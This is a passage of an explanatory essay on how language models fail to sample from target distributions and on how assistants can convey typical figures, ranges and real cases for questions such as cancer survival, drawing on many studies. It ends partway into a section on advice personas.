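The correct description of a 70-30 split never changes, so a model that always gives its single best answer can describe the split perfectly, but correct draws have to vary from call to call. Each call starts afresh, so the model can't adjust for having already answered "A" nine times. The only randomness comes from the software's draw from the token probabilities. To get the split right, the model would have to turn the numbers it has read into next-token probabilities of 70% for "A" and 30% for "B". Training that scores one answer at a time does little to teach this, since "A" is a perfectly good answer.

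A list is easier because the model can see what it has written so far. Jang and colleagues found that the 20 answers in a list did not behave like independent draws. For a fair coin, GPT-4o tended to alternate heads and tails. For every target, it put the answers in nearly the same order in every list. It was writing out the right number of each answer, which describes the range rather than drawing from it. When the researchers asked for a list of only one item, the results were as bad as they had been without a list.

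*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in Google's Gemini models. When asked for 1,024 random digits in one reply, the models sometimes repeated a cycle of ten digits. The first value or two of each batch also failed to follow the target distribution across runs. Someone who asks for a list and uses only the first item may therefore gain nothing.

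### Why a higher temperature does not help

In principle, a high enough temperature could make the model produce B again. Jang and colleagues found that on some targets the top answer's score was more than 14 points above the next one's. A gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as probable as B. Temperature divides the scores, so at temperature T this ratio becomes e^(14/T). A 70-30 split needs a ratio of 2.33, which requires a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting A would still be about 1,100 times as probable as B.

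A temperature of 17 would also ruin the rest of the output, since a nonsense token that scored 30 points below A would be about a sixth as likely as A. It would work only for this target, because the right temperature depends on both the gap in scores and the target split. For one distribution over five answers, Jang and colleagues put the required temperature at 56 or more.

Telling GPT-4o that A should come up 70% of the time made things worse. A's lead over B grew from 6.5 points, when the prompt didn't mention percentages, to 14.75 points.

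Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a small Llama model for a random US state and gave the software the number of acceptable tokens at each step. Keeping exactly that many of the top-ranked tokens and flattening their probabilities produced valid states with full variety. So the model had ranked the acceptable tokens first, but ordinary software doesn't have the number it needs to cut the list in the right place. The same method didn't immediately give high variety on strings of random digits.

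Higher temperatures do help when the gaps are smaller. When Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from 0.1 to 1.2 in *UnpredictaBench*, the share of sampling tasks it passed went from 5% to 40%. But Gu and colleagues went as high as 10 with Qwen3 models and still got distributions that clearly failed statistical tests, along with many malformed answers.

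### Worse after every stage of training

To see when the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family that preceded Olmo 3. The average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Fine-tuning and preference training increased the distance by about the same amount, whereas in Olmo 3 fine-tuning removed most of the variety. The stages always came in this order, so we can't tell from these figures what preference training would have done on its own.

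The distance also rose in three other model families, from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's public description of its model mentions fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

In these comparisons, the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, which might have given the base models an advantage. Another experiment removed that difference by using the same prompt throughout. The researchers calculated how tuning had changed a model's internal numbers, then added varying amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Training the base model on much more text and code, without instructions,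 did not increase the distance (0.168). This is good evidence that learning to follow instructions, rather than extra training as such, makes small models worse at drawing from a range of answers.

Base models are not good at drawing from a range of answers either. All three missed both targets with five unequal or clustered answers by more than 0.2. They came within 0.2 of the other three targets, which were a fair coin, a 70-30 split and an even choice among five numbers. Gu and colleagues found that, for a random digit, the base Olmo 3 model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the model trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and in every pair the tuned model chose numbers less evenly.

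### Newer models and models that can run code

Jang and colleagues repeated the request for a number from 1 to 100 with five other tuned models.

| Model | Favorite number | Share of calls | Different numbers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
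| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4's draws are far from fair, since 200 fair draws would include about 87 different numbers, but it doesn't give the same answer every time. Its distance from the target was 0.13 on the 70-30 type of target, and Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.055 on a fair coin. "Cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. But the five newer models missed by more than 0.2 on 21 of 25 combinations of model and target, even though all five produced accurate lists.

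UnpredictaBench is a broader test, with 448 tasks such as drawing from a named distribution, shuffling a short list, or guessing how many of six components will fail an inspection. Abaskohi and colleagues drew 100 answers per task and compared them with 10,000 true draws. A model failed a task only if chance would produce a mismatch that large less than once in 10,000 times. Even by this lenient standard, the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 24%, GPT-5.4 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5%, while a random number generator passed them all. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o at picking numbers but worse here, so newer models don't reliably draw better. With only two draws per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98%, so someone who looks at one or two answers will rarely notice the problem.

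A model's failure to draw from a range of answers can matter a good deal in practice. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to act as a guard who inspects one of four servers on each request, and told them to choose each server equally often. Against a guard who does this, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. The models inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who had watched them would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

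All these models are behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the exact rates may have changed.

A model that can run code can call a random number generator instead of choosing an answer itself. The generator computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the programs called the generator correctly but didn't set a seed, and the environment that ran them seems to have started from the same state each time. The results were as repetitive as before. The researchers then told the models to set the seed, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this reliably and its draws were fair, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the line out. Seeding from the time can also fail if many calls run at almost the same moment. When the researchers asked a model to make up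 a seed, it picked some seeds more often than others.

The most dependable method was to supply the random number in the prompt, since the models could not produce one themselves. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colors, a Qwen3 model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and answered "purple", the fifth color, because the number fell in the fifth part. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for choosing evenly, and those with at least 8 billion also passed one for matching a bell curve.

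### Simulated survey respondents

Silicon sampling is the use of language models in place of survey participants. In the standard version, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers give the model a short description of a person, ask it a survey question, and repeat this with many different descriptions. They then count the answers as if they came from a sample of real people.

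A simulated survey works only if the model draws each answer at random from those that people fitting the description would give. If 60% of every demographic group agrees with a statement, but the model always gives a group's most common answer, the survey will show 100% agreement.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions, each with five answers on a scale, from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. The researchers described 100 people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and pooled the replies. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46. When they instead used a single request for the whole distribution of answers, with no invented people, the average distance was 0.22.

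Here the prompt didn't contain the answer, so GPT-4o must have drawn on what it had learned about American opinion. The distance of 0.22 is still large, since more than a fifth of the respondents would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. Pew also publishes its results, and a model may know much less about a group that nobody has surveyed. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how good a description will be without real answers to compare it with.

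They ruled out two other explanations for the poor result with simulated people. One was that the invented people differed from those who answered each question, but using descriptions of Pew's actual respondents gave 0.48, no better than before. The other was that the model knew nothing about some topics, but even on the 25 questions it described worst, pooled answers were further off (0.49) than the descriptions (0.34). More direct evidence comes from asking the same simulated person the same question 50 times. In 57% of the cases they tried, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. That would be reasonable for one real individual, but the six demographic facts that describe a simulated person fit thousands of people who disagree with each other.

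Some simulations need a separate answer from each person, so a description of the range isn't enough. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, whereas varying only the spacing and punctuation did almost nothing. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method gave a slightly smaller distance (0.28) than asking for the distribution (0.29), so description isn't always more accurate.

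### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues turned models' ability to describe a range of answers into a general method called verbalized sampling. The user gives the model a ready-made prompt, then makes an ordinary request, such as for a short story about a bear. The prompt instructs the model to generate five possible responses to each request, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10.

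They argue that different prompts collapse to different modes. If a tuned model always gives its most probable reply, a request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke. A request for five jokes gets the most typical list of five, with every joke weighted equally. A request for five jokes with probabilities gets the most typical distribution, which they expect to resemble the one the base model learned. The model is equally predictable in all three cases, but the distribution it gives contains several jokes.

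The first part of this argument fits what Jang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o's lists. It is harder to show that the distribution resembles the base model's, and the evidence for this comes mainly from simple questions such as naming a US state.

In poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as direct requests. They also measured variety in poems at different stages of training in the Tülu 3 family. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4%, where 100% would mean completely unrelated poems. After preference training, poems from direct requests scored 10.8%, or 23.8% of the base model's level, while verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of that level. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones.

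Some of this gain comes just from asking for several answers. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several in a list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone accounts for more than 90% of the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to matter more.

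Two later papers found no such advantage. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking for all possible answers with asking for the answers and their probabilities. On questions with a known set of answers, such as countries in North America, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the set without probabilities and 84% with them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 89% and 90%. On open-ended requests, where the score also counts quality, both models did slightly worse with probabilities.

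Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling and every other earlier method they tried, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they tuned the number of answers per list and collected up to 512 answers per request, instead of a few dozen at most. So verbalized sampling may still help someone who wants five poems, but the newer results give little reason to add probabilities when the only aim is many different answers.

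Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on, and that single answers were better on average. On one set of requests, a randomly chosen model's answers were about a third as long when it listed them all together as when it gave them one at a time.

Geng and colleagues' method uses a random number generator outside the model to make choices. For a story, the model first identifies the choices to be made, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the setting, the generator picks one, and the model then lists characters that suit it. If the generator picks ancient Rome, the next list may include gladiators, who would probably never appear in a general list of characters. With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 responses to chat requests made this way were as varied as 256 made from plain lists. The method works even when the software always takes the most probable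 token, because all the randomness comes from the generator. But the generator is equally likely to pick any option on a list, however rare that option is in the world, so the varied results are not representative.

### What a stated probability refers to

When a model writes "probability: 0.10" beside an answer, the number could refer to how often something occurs in the world, how often it appears in the training text, or how often the model itself would give that answer. These can be very different. About 12% of Americans live in California, but when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a state, its answer was California 95% of the time, and New York appeared most often in the text they counted.

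We can check a number against the world only if we know which part of the world it describes. This was possible in the survey experiment because Pew had asked a defined group of people the same question. "Name a US state" has no such reference until someone specifies one, for example that the numbers should follow population. The only frequency a joke about coffee has in the world is how often people tell it.

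Most companies don't publish their training text, so researchers usually can't check a model against it directly. For US states, Zhang and colleagues used a public collection as a substitute. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers matched it closely (a KL divergence of 0.12), but they were averaged over ten replies, so a single reply may be further off. Researchers could do the direct check on a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3. Counting state names would be fairly easy, but for jokes they would first have to decide which texts count as the same joke.

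The model's own behavior is the easiest to check, because anyone can repeat the request without asking for probabilities and count the answers. Jang and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The distributions it stated for the 100 opinion questions were much closer to Pew's results for the American public (an average distance of 0.24) than to the pooled answers of its own simulated people (0.51).

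For longer texts, a stated probability can't be the chance of getting those exact words, which is practically zero. At most, it could be the chance of getting a story of that kind, and the model's output doesn't show how broad the kind is.

The stated probability may not be an estimate of any frequency. If the prompt asks for responses with probabilities below 0.10, a model can write 0.08 just to comply. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a "probability", and each of the three words increased variety. Confidence normally means how sure someone is of being right, not how often an answer occurs. The choice of word made so little difference, which suggests that asking for numbers works partly as a cue to spread the answers out, and this cue can work even if the numbers are wrong.

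## When a factual question needs a typical figure, a real case or the range

Unlike a request for a coffee joke, a question about waiting times, prices or survival after a diagnosis has real frequencies behind it, which an assistant can get right or wrong. The assistant also has to choose between a typical figure, a real case and the range, and the best choice depends on how the asker will use the answer.

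### Which single figure is best

Which of two forecasts is better depends on the penalty for error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, assigns a penalty to every pair of forecast and outcome, and defines the best forecast as the one with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean. If it is the size of the error, the best is the median. If every miss carries the same penalty, however large the miss, the best is the mode or, for a continuous quantity like time, the middle of the interval most likely to contain the outcome.

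The seven clinic patients who waited 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 125 minutes show the difference.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average error (minutes) | Exact hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 2,196 | 25.0 | 2 of 7 |
| 15 (median) | 1,796 | 22.1 | 1 of 7 |
| 30 (mean) | 1,571 | 27.1 | 1 of 7 |

Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. Suppose a patient has to pay for parking before going in, and paying for a minute too few is four times as bad as paying for a minute too many. The best forecast is then the 80th percentile (4/(4 + 1)), which is 30 minutes. If a minute too few is nine times as bad, it is the 90th percentile, or 125 minutes. An assistant that answers "about 15 minutes" gives the correct median, but three of the seven drivers who relied on it would overstay.

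Gneiting shows that a forecaster who always gives the same number can outscore an expert when nobody has specified the penalty for errors. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew how the price was generated and always gave the correct mean. Another always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. The third had a slightly lower average error than the first (0.96 against 0.97), and the second had the lowest error when errors were measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that a request for a forecast should state either the penalty or the summary wanted, such as the mean.

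Users rarely say which kind of figure they want. When researchers asked GPT-4 to play a doctor and give a recovery time, for example, they didn't specify a mean, a median or a safe upper limit. An assistant can still say which kind it is giving. "Half of patients wait less than 15 minutes" is only a few words longer than "15 minutes", and it tells the user that the other half wait at least that long.

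### An eight-month median

In July 1982, the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually linked to asbestos. In *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985, reprinted 2013), he describes reading in a medical library that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months. He suspected that most people would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months."

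Gould asked instead which half of the patients he was likely to be in. He was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent treatment. He also reasoned that survival times must have a long tail on the right, since nobody can live less than zero months after diagnosis but some people may live for years. The published curve did have such a tail, and it described patients on conventional treatment, whereas he had joined an experimental one. He lived another 20 years and died of a different cancer, according to the sociology site The Society Pages.

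Gould blamed the misreading on an old habit of treating the average as real and the variation around it as error, which is roughly how Quetelet saw his averages. He thought the variation was real and the average was an abstraction.

A pooled median may not fit any of the groups it covers. Suppose half the patients with a disease belong to a group with a median survival of 4 months, and half to a group with a median of 19 months. If a constant share of the survivors in each group dies every month, the pooled median is 8 months. That is twice the first group's median and less than half the second's. Patients who know their group should use that group's figure.

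Gould didn't have a figure for young patients diagnosed early, so he knew which way to adjust the eight months but not by how much. Narrower groups also contain fewer people, which makes their figures less certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, separates randomness in the data from lack of knowledge, which more data can usually reduce. A range can express either. In a group with a true median survival of 12 months, half the patients might die between 5 and 24 months after diagnosis, and studying more patients won't narrow that range. But if researchers have followed only 20 patients, a 95% interval for the median will typically run from about 6 to 22 months. With 2,000 patients, it would shrink to less than a month on either side of the estimate. An assistant that answers "6 to 22 months" therefore has to say whether it means the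 variation among patients or the uncertainty about the median.

### Worst, typical and best cases

Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and other Australian oncologists have developed a way to turn one estimate into a range that a patient can use. In an early study, *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 people with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. Half the patients lived at least as long as the oncologist's median estimate, so the estimates were right on average. But they were poor predictions for individual patients. Only 29% were within about a third of the patient's actual survival time, and only 5% of patients died within a month of the predicted date.

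Survival in this group closely followed an exponential curve with a median of 12 months. On such a curve, the share of patients still alive after t months is

share alive = 2^(−t/12)

The share halves every 12 months, to 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Stockler and colleagues proposed simple multiples of the median as a rough guide to the rest of the curve, and later revised them.

| With a median of 12 months | Exponential curve | 2005 multiples | Later multiples |
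|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten die within | 1.8 months | 2 months (1/6) | 3 months (1/4) |
| The middle half die between | 5 and 24 months | 6 and 24 months (1/2 and 2) | 6 and 24 months (1/2 and 2) |
| One in ten live past | 40 months | 36 to 48 months (3 to 4) | 36 months (3) |

On an exact exponential curve, 16% of patients would die within 3 months, not 10%. The later multiples come from clinical trials, whose patients are more alike and usually well enough to start treatment, so fewer die early.

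Different decisions depend on different rows, and the median isn't much help with some of them. A patient who wonders whether a will can wait needs to know that one in ten die within about two months. A patient who wonders how long savings must last needs to know that a year's money would run out too soon for half of these patients, and that 40 months' worth would be enough for nine in ten.

Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, tested the later multiples with 33 oncologists and 222 patients. The oncologist estimated each patient's median survival, and a web page converted it into worst-case, most likely and best-case scenarios. Of the patients, 7% died within their worst-case time, 51% died within the most likely range, and 13% lived into the best case, close to the intended 10%, 50% and 10%. The remaining 29% fell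 into gaps between the scenarios, such as 3 to 6 months for a patient with a 12-month median.

The multiples fail when the survival curve has another shape. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, examined 15 trials of newer drugs for this skin cancer. With a combination of immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack the cancer, median survival was 73 months. The rule puts the worst-case time at a quarter of that, or 18 months, but one in ten patients had died within about 4 months. The 73-month figure comes from a single treatment group, because the others hadn't been followed for long enough, but the rule also overestimated the worst-case time in every other immunotherapy group that the researchers could check. These drugs probably work for years in some patients and hardly at all in others, so the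 median is a poor guide to early deaths. The researchers suggest giving the share of patients alive after one, two and five years, which was 77%, 64% and 51% for the combination.

Lung cancer trials show a similar pattern. *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* reports that a quarter of the median survival time gave an accurate worst case in 7 of 13 groups treated with immunotherapy and chemotherapy, but in only 1 of 9 treated with immunotherapy alone. An assistant that applied the rule to every cancer would give some patients a falsely reassuring worst case, so it should use the published survival curve where there is one.

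### What people understand and what they prefer

Of the patients who answered Nahm and colleagues' questionnaire, 91% found the three scenarios helpful and 56% said they gave them hope, but 41% found them upsetting and 30% felt worried or anxious. Everyone in the trial had wanted numbers, and no comparison group received only a median, so these figures can't show that scenarios work better. In an earlier survey by the same group, 88% of 505 people with experience of cancer preferred three scenarios and 5% preferred the median alone. However, they were choosing for a hypothetical patient, and their preference doesn't show that they understood the format.

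Medians are hard to understand too. *Cancer patients' preferences for written prognostic information provided outside the clinical context* reports that patients commonly took "median survival" to mean the average. Patients who are given explicit numbers may also still wrongly believe that treatment can cure them. In a Japanese pilot study, *Development of the Japanese version of an information aid*, patients with advanced lung cancer received numerical information about their prognosis. They stayed hopeful and did not become more anxious, but 80% gave answers inconsistent with knowing that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them. An assistant that gives a survival range may therefore also need to say plainly whether the treatment can cure the disease.

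Some people don't want any figure. In *Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients*, 36% of 120 patients wanted to know neither their chance of surviving ten years nor their life expectancy. The clinical guidance in *Clinician–patient communication* is to ask first what the patient wants to know, then give a range instead of one time point and explain its limits. An assistant can do the same, since a person who asks about side effects hasn't necessarily asked how long they will live.

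Ranges can also fail because readers dislike them. In a 1995 paper, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster described two estimates of US government spending on education in 1987, $20 billion to $40 billion and $18 billion to $20 billion. The correct figure was $22.5 billion, yet most people preferred the second estimate, which was narrower but didn't include it. If the raters in preference training share this taste, they may reward assistants for ranges that are too narrow, though the experiment didn't test that.

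People who accept a range may still misread it. In experiments published in 2013, Sousan Savelli and Susan Joslyn gave people a range for a single forecast temperature, such as tomorrow's high. When the range appeared as a bracket in a picture, many took its two ends to be the day's high and the night's low. A patient given a survival range of 6 to 24 months could similarly take 24 months to be the longest anyone lives. Adding, for example, that a quarter of patients live longer than 24 months can prevent this.

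Two studies suggest that numbers express uncertainty better than vague warnings, though neither was about frightening personal news. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported experiments with several thousand people who read figures such as the unemployment rate. Adding a numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower reduced trust more. In a 2012 study by Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people had to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature.

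Vague words such as "possible" also cause trouble. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested what numbers language models attach to such words. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people do, but the numbers for "possible" varied more than those for any other word. A patient who reads that long survival is "possible" can't tell whether the assistant means one patient in three or one in a thousand.

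### What a real case can prove

Even a correct range omits how things happen. A case report can describe which symptom came first, what the doctors mistook it for, and what changed their minds. A student can learn from it how a misdiagnosis comes about, which a misdiagnosis rate doesn't explain. One documented case is also enough to show that something can happen, such as a patient living for ten years with a disease, or a healthy person having the odd bones in Grashey's pictures.

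But we can learn very little from one case about how often a thing happens. Suppose 1% of patients with some disease live for ten years. Among 1,000 patients, the chance that at least one will is above 99.99%. If the share were 10%, it would be practically certain. A newspaper could therefore find a survivor to interview either way, and a reader of the interview couldn't tell whether the share was 1% or 10%.

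The cases we hear about are also selected. Gould's essay explains well how to read a median, but we have it because he lived to write it. A patient who reasoned just as well but died after six months would probably not have published anything. In their editorial *Accentuating the Positive*, Kiely and Stockler write that many patients with incurable cancer "cling to stories of long-term survivors" and hope to be one too.

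Telling people that a case is unusual may not stop them from generalizing from it. In 1980, the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard who was either humane or brutal. The interview changed people's opinions of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that the guard was not at all typical.

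Showing the frequencies clearly may work better than a warning. In a 2005 study by Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel, people chose between two treatments for a heart condition. Everyone saw the same success rates, but the mix of patients' stories varied. The stories influenced people's choices when the rates appeared only as numbers. They had little effect when people also saw a diagram of how many patients out of 100 each treatment helped and answered a short quiz about it. An assistant could similarly give the range first, in numbers of people, then add a case and say where in the range it falls.

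The case has to be real to serve as evidence. An assistant should take it from a source that the reader can look up, such as a published case report, and should not change the patient's age or add symptoms to make the story clearer. If it can't find a suitable case, it should say so. An invented patient can still help explain what a 12-month median means, as long as the assistant labels the patient as invented. Without the label, readers may mistake the example for evidence, including the stereotypes that models tend to put into invented patients.

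### How well models state ranges and tell patients apart

Most of the recent tests measure what a model can state when told to give a range or a probability, not how often an assistant offers a range to someone who just asks "How long have I got?"

In one of these tests, on prognosis, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol written descriptions of real cancer patients from two large collections of records. The model estimated each patient's probability of being alive at 21 points between 0 and 10 years. The researchers converted these probabilities into an expected survival time and compared it with the estimate from a random survival forest, a statistical method they had trained on records of the same cancer.

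For lung cancer in one collection, the model was wrong by 2.35 years on average and the trained method by 2.16 years. The model did well for one with no special training, but both errors are large for a disease that often kills within a few years. That is a good reason to give patients a range instead of either estimate.

The model was worse at ranking patients by risk. The researchers measured this with the concordance index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner. Guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the trained method for all five cancers in both collections. For prostate cancer in one collection, it had the smaller average error (5.52 years against 6.58) but the lower concordance (0.75 against 0.82). So a model can estimate roughly how long people with a disease live and still be less reliable about whether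 a particular patient will do better or worse than most, which is what someone in Gould's position would need to know.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to underestimate long survival. Some of the error comes from the prompt, which stopped at 10 years. But the model's average curves fitted the observed ones best over the first 3 years in one collection and the first 5 in the other, and after that they tended to fall too low. A patient who asked the model about the best case might get an overly pessimistic answer.

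Models also struggle with subgroups outside medicine. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics about narrowly defined groups in large public datasets, and to state how uncertain they were. Their estimates were often no better than estimates calculated from a handful of people sampled from the group, and sometimes worse. Still, combining the models' estimates with a little real data tended to give more accurate results than using the data alone.

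Models also tend to state ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several small models for rough estimates, each with an interval, of quantities such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Intervals that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%. The researchers suggest that models behave as if they were working from only part of the distribution, without its tails.

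Newer and larger models do better, but they are still overconfident. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models that could search for information made numerical forecasts with 90% intervals. The intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4, and no model reached 90%. These three models' intervals therefore missed about one outcome in four or five, instead of one in ten.

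Developers can correct much of this if they have enough questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the right answers fell outside a model's intervals on 500 such questions, then used those measurements to widen its intervals on new questions. The widened intervals contained the right answer about as often as intended. A person asking a chat assistant a single question about their own illness can't make this correction. If they plan around the assistant's worst case, they should allow for something worse and ask which study or group of patients the range comes from.

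## One answer or many for creative, practical and contested requests

A request for a story plot has no single correct answer, unlike a survival estimate, which can be checked against how long patients live. Suppose 200 students with the same homework each ask an assistant for a plot about loneliness, and all of them get the same one about a lighthouse keeper. Each student may have a better plot than they would have thought of alone, but the teacher has to read 200 stories with the same plot.

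An assistant can vary its suggestions within one answer, across one person's repeated requests, or across different users. It can do any one of these without the others, as the table shows for requests to name a bakery.

| What the assistant does | Names in one answer | One person asks again | Two people ask once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same name | 1 | Same name | Same name |
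| Gives everyone the same five names | 5 | Same five | Same five, but they may choose differently |
| Draws one of 100 names each time | 1 | New name 99% of the time | Different names 99% of the time |
| Draws one of 100 names per person and remembers it | 1 | Same name | Different names 99% of the time |

The fixed list of five suits a baker who wants to choose. But if most bakers take the first name, their shops will still share a name. So whether AI makes people's work more alike depends on both how varied its answers are and what people do with them.

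### Stories and ideas

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Six hundred other people then rated the stories. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4% on average, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained little. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas resembled one another more than stories by people who worked alone. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the ideas but readers get a narrower set of stories.

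The design made sameness likely, since everyone with the same topic used the same model. A different model might have had less effect. In a study from about the same time, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. The text people added themselves stayed as varied, so the sameness came from the passages the model supplied.

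In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed earlier brainstorming experiments and found that using ChatGPT usually made a group's ideas less varied. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people, working independently with ChatGPT, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

AI suggestions can also shift people's writing toward one group's habits. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward American styles. When Indians began to write about a favorite food or holiday, the model tended to suggest pizza or Christmas. An average measure of similarity would show that the two groups' writing had become more alike, but not that one group's writing had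 changed more than the other's.

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found a different result in a study of more than 800 people in over 40 countries. Participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas, some of them from AI. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more varied but had no detectable effect on how creative individual ideas were. The study added AI ideas to a changing pool of other people's ideas, whereas in the toy task each person consulted ChatGPT separately about the same problem.

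The prompt explains part of the gap too. Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for new products for college students, using many different prompts. With simple prompts, its ideas were much more alike than students' ideas. When a prompt told it to list ideas first and then make them bolder and more different, its ideas were almost as varied as the students'. This helps one person who wants many ideas, but people who each use the same improved prompt may still get overlapping lists.

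Giving a model varied sources isn't enough to make its answers varied. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) studied assistants that search for documents before they answer, and found that the answers stayed repetitive even when the documents disagreed. In their method, the model reviews its earlier answers, identifies a viewpoint they left out, searches the web for evidence about that viewpoint, and writes a new answer around it. This roughly doubled the variety of answers, with little loss of quality as judged by a model.

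One of their two measures breaks the answers into points and calculates what share of them are distinct. As with the repeated list of metaphors for time, four answers that all give the same five points score low, even though someone who reads only one answer still learns all five. The method helps a user or program that collects several answers, and this score partly reflects that aim.

### Advice that rarely pushes back

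A good adviser adapts to the problem. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,280 situations that people had posted on Reddit. They sorted the models' replies into five kinds. A "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges, and both help the person think and choose. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help. An "Enabler" comforts without regard to the facts or the person's own judgment, and a "Doomer" criticizes without offering a way forward.

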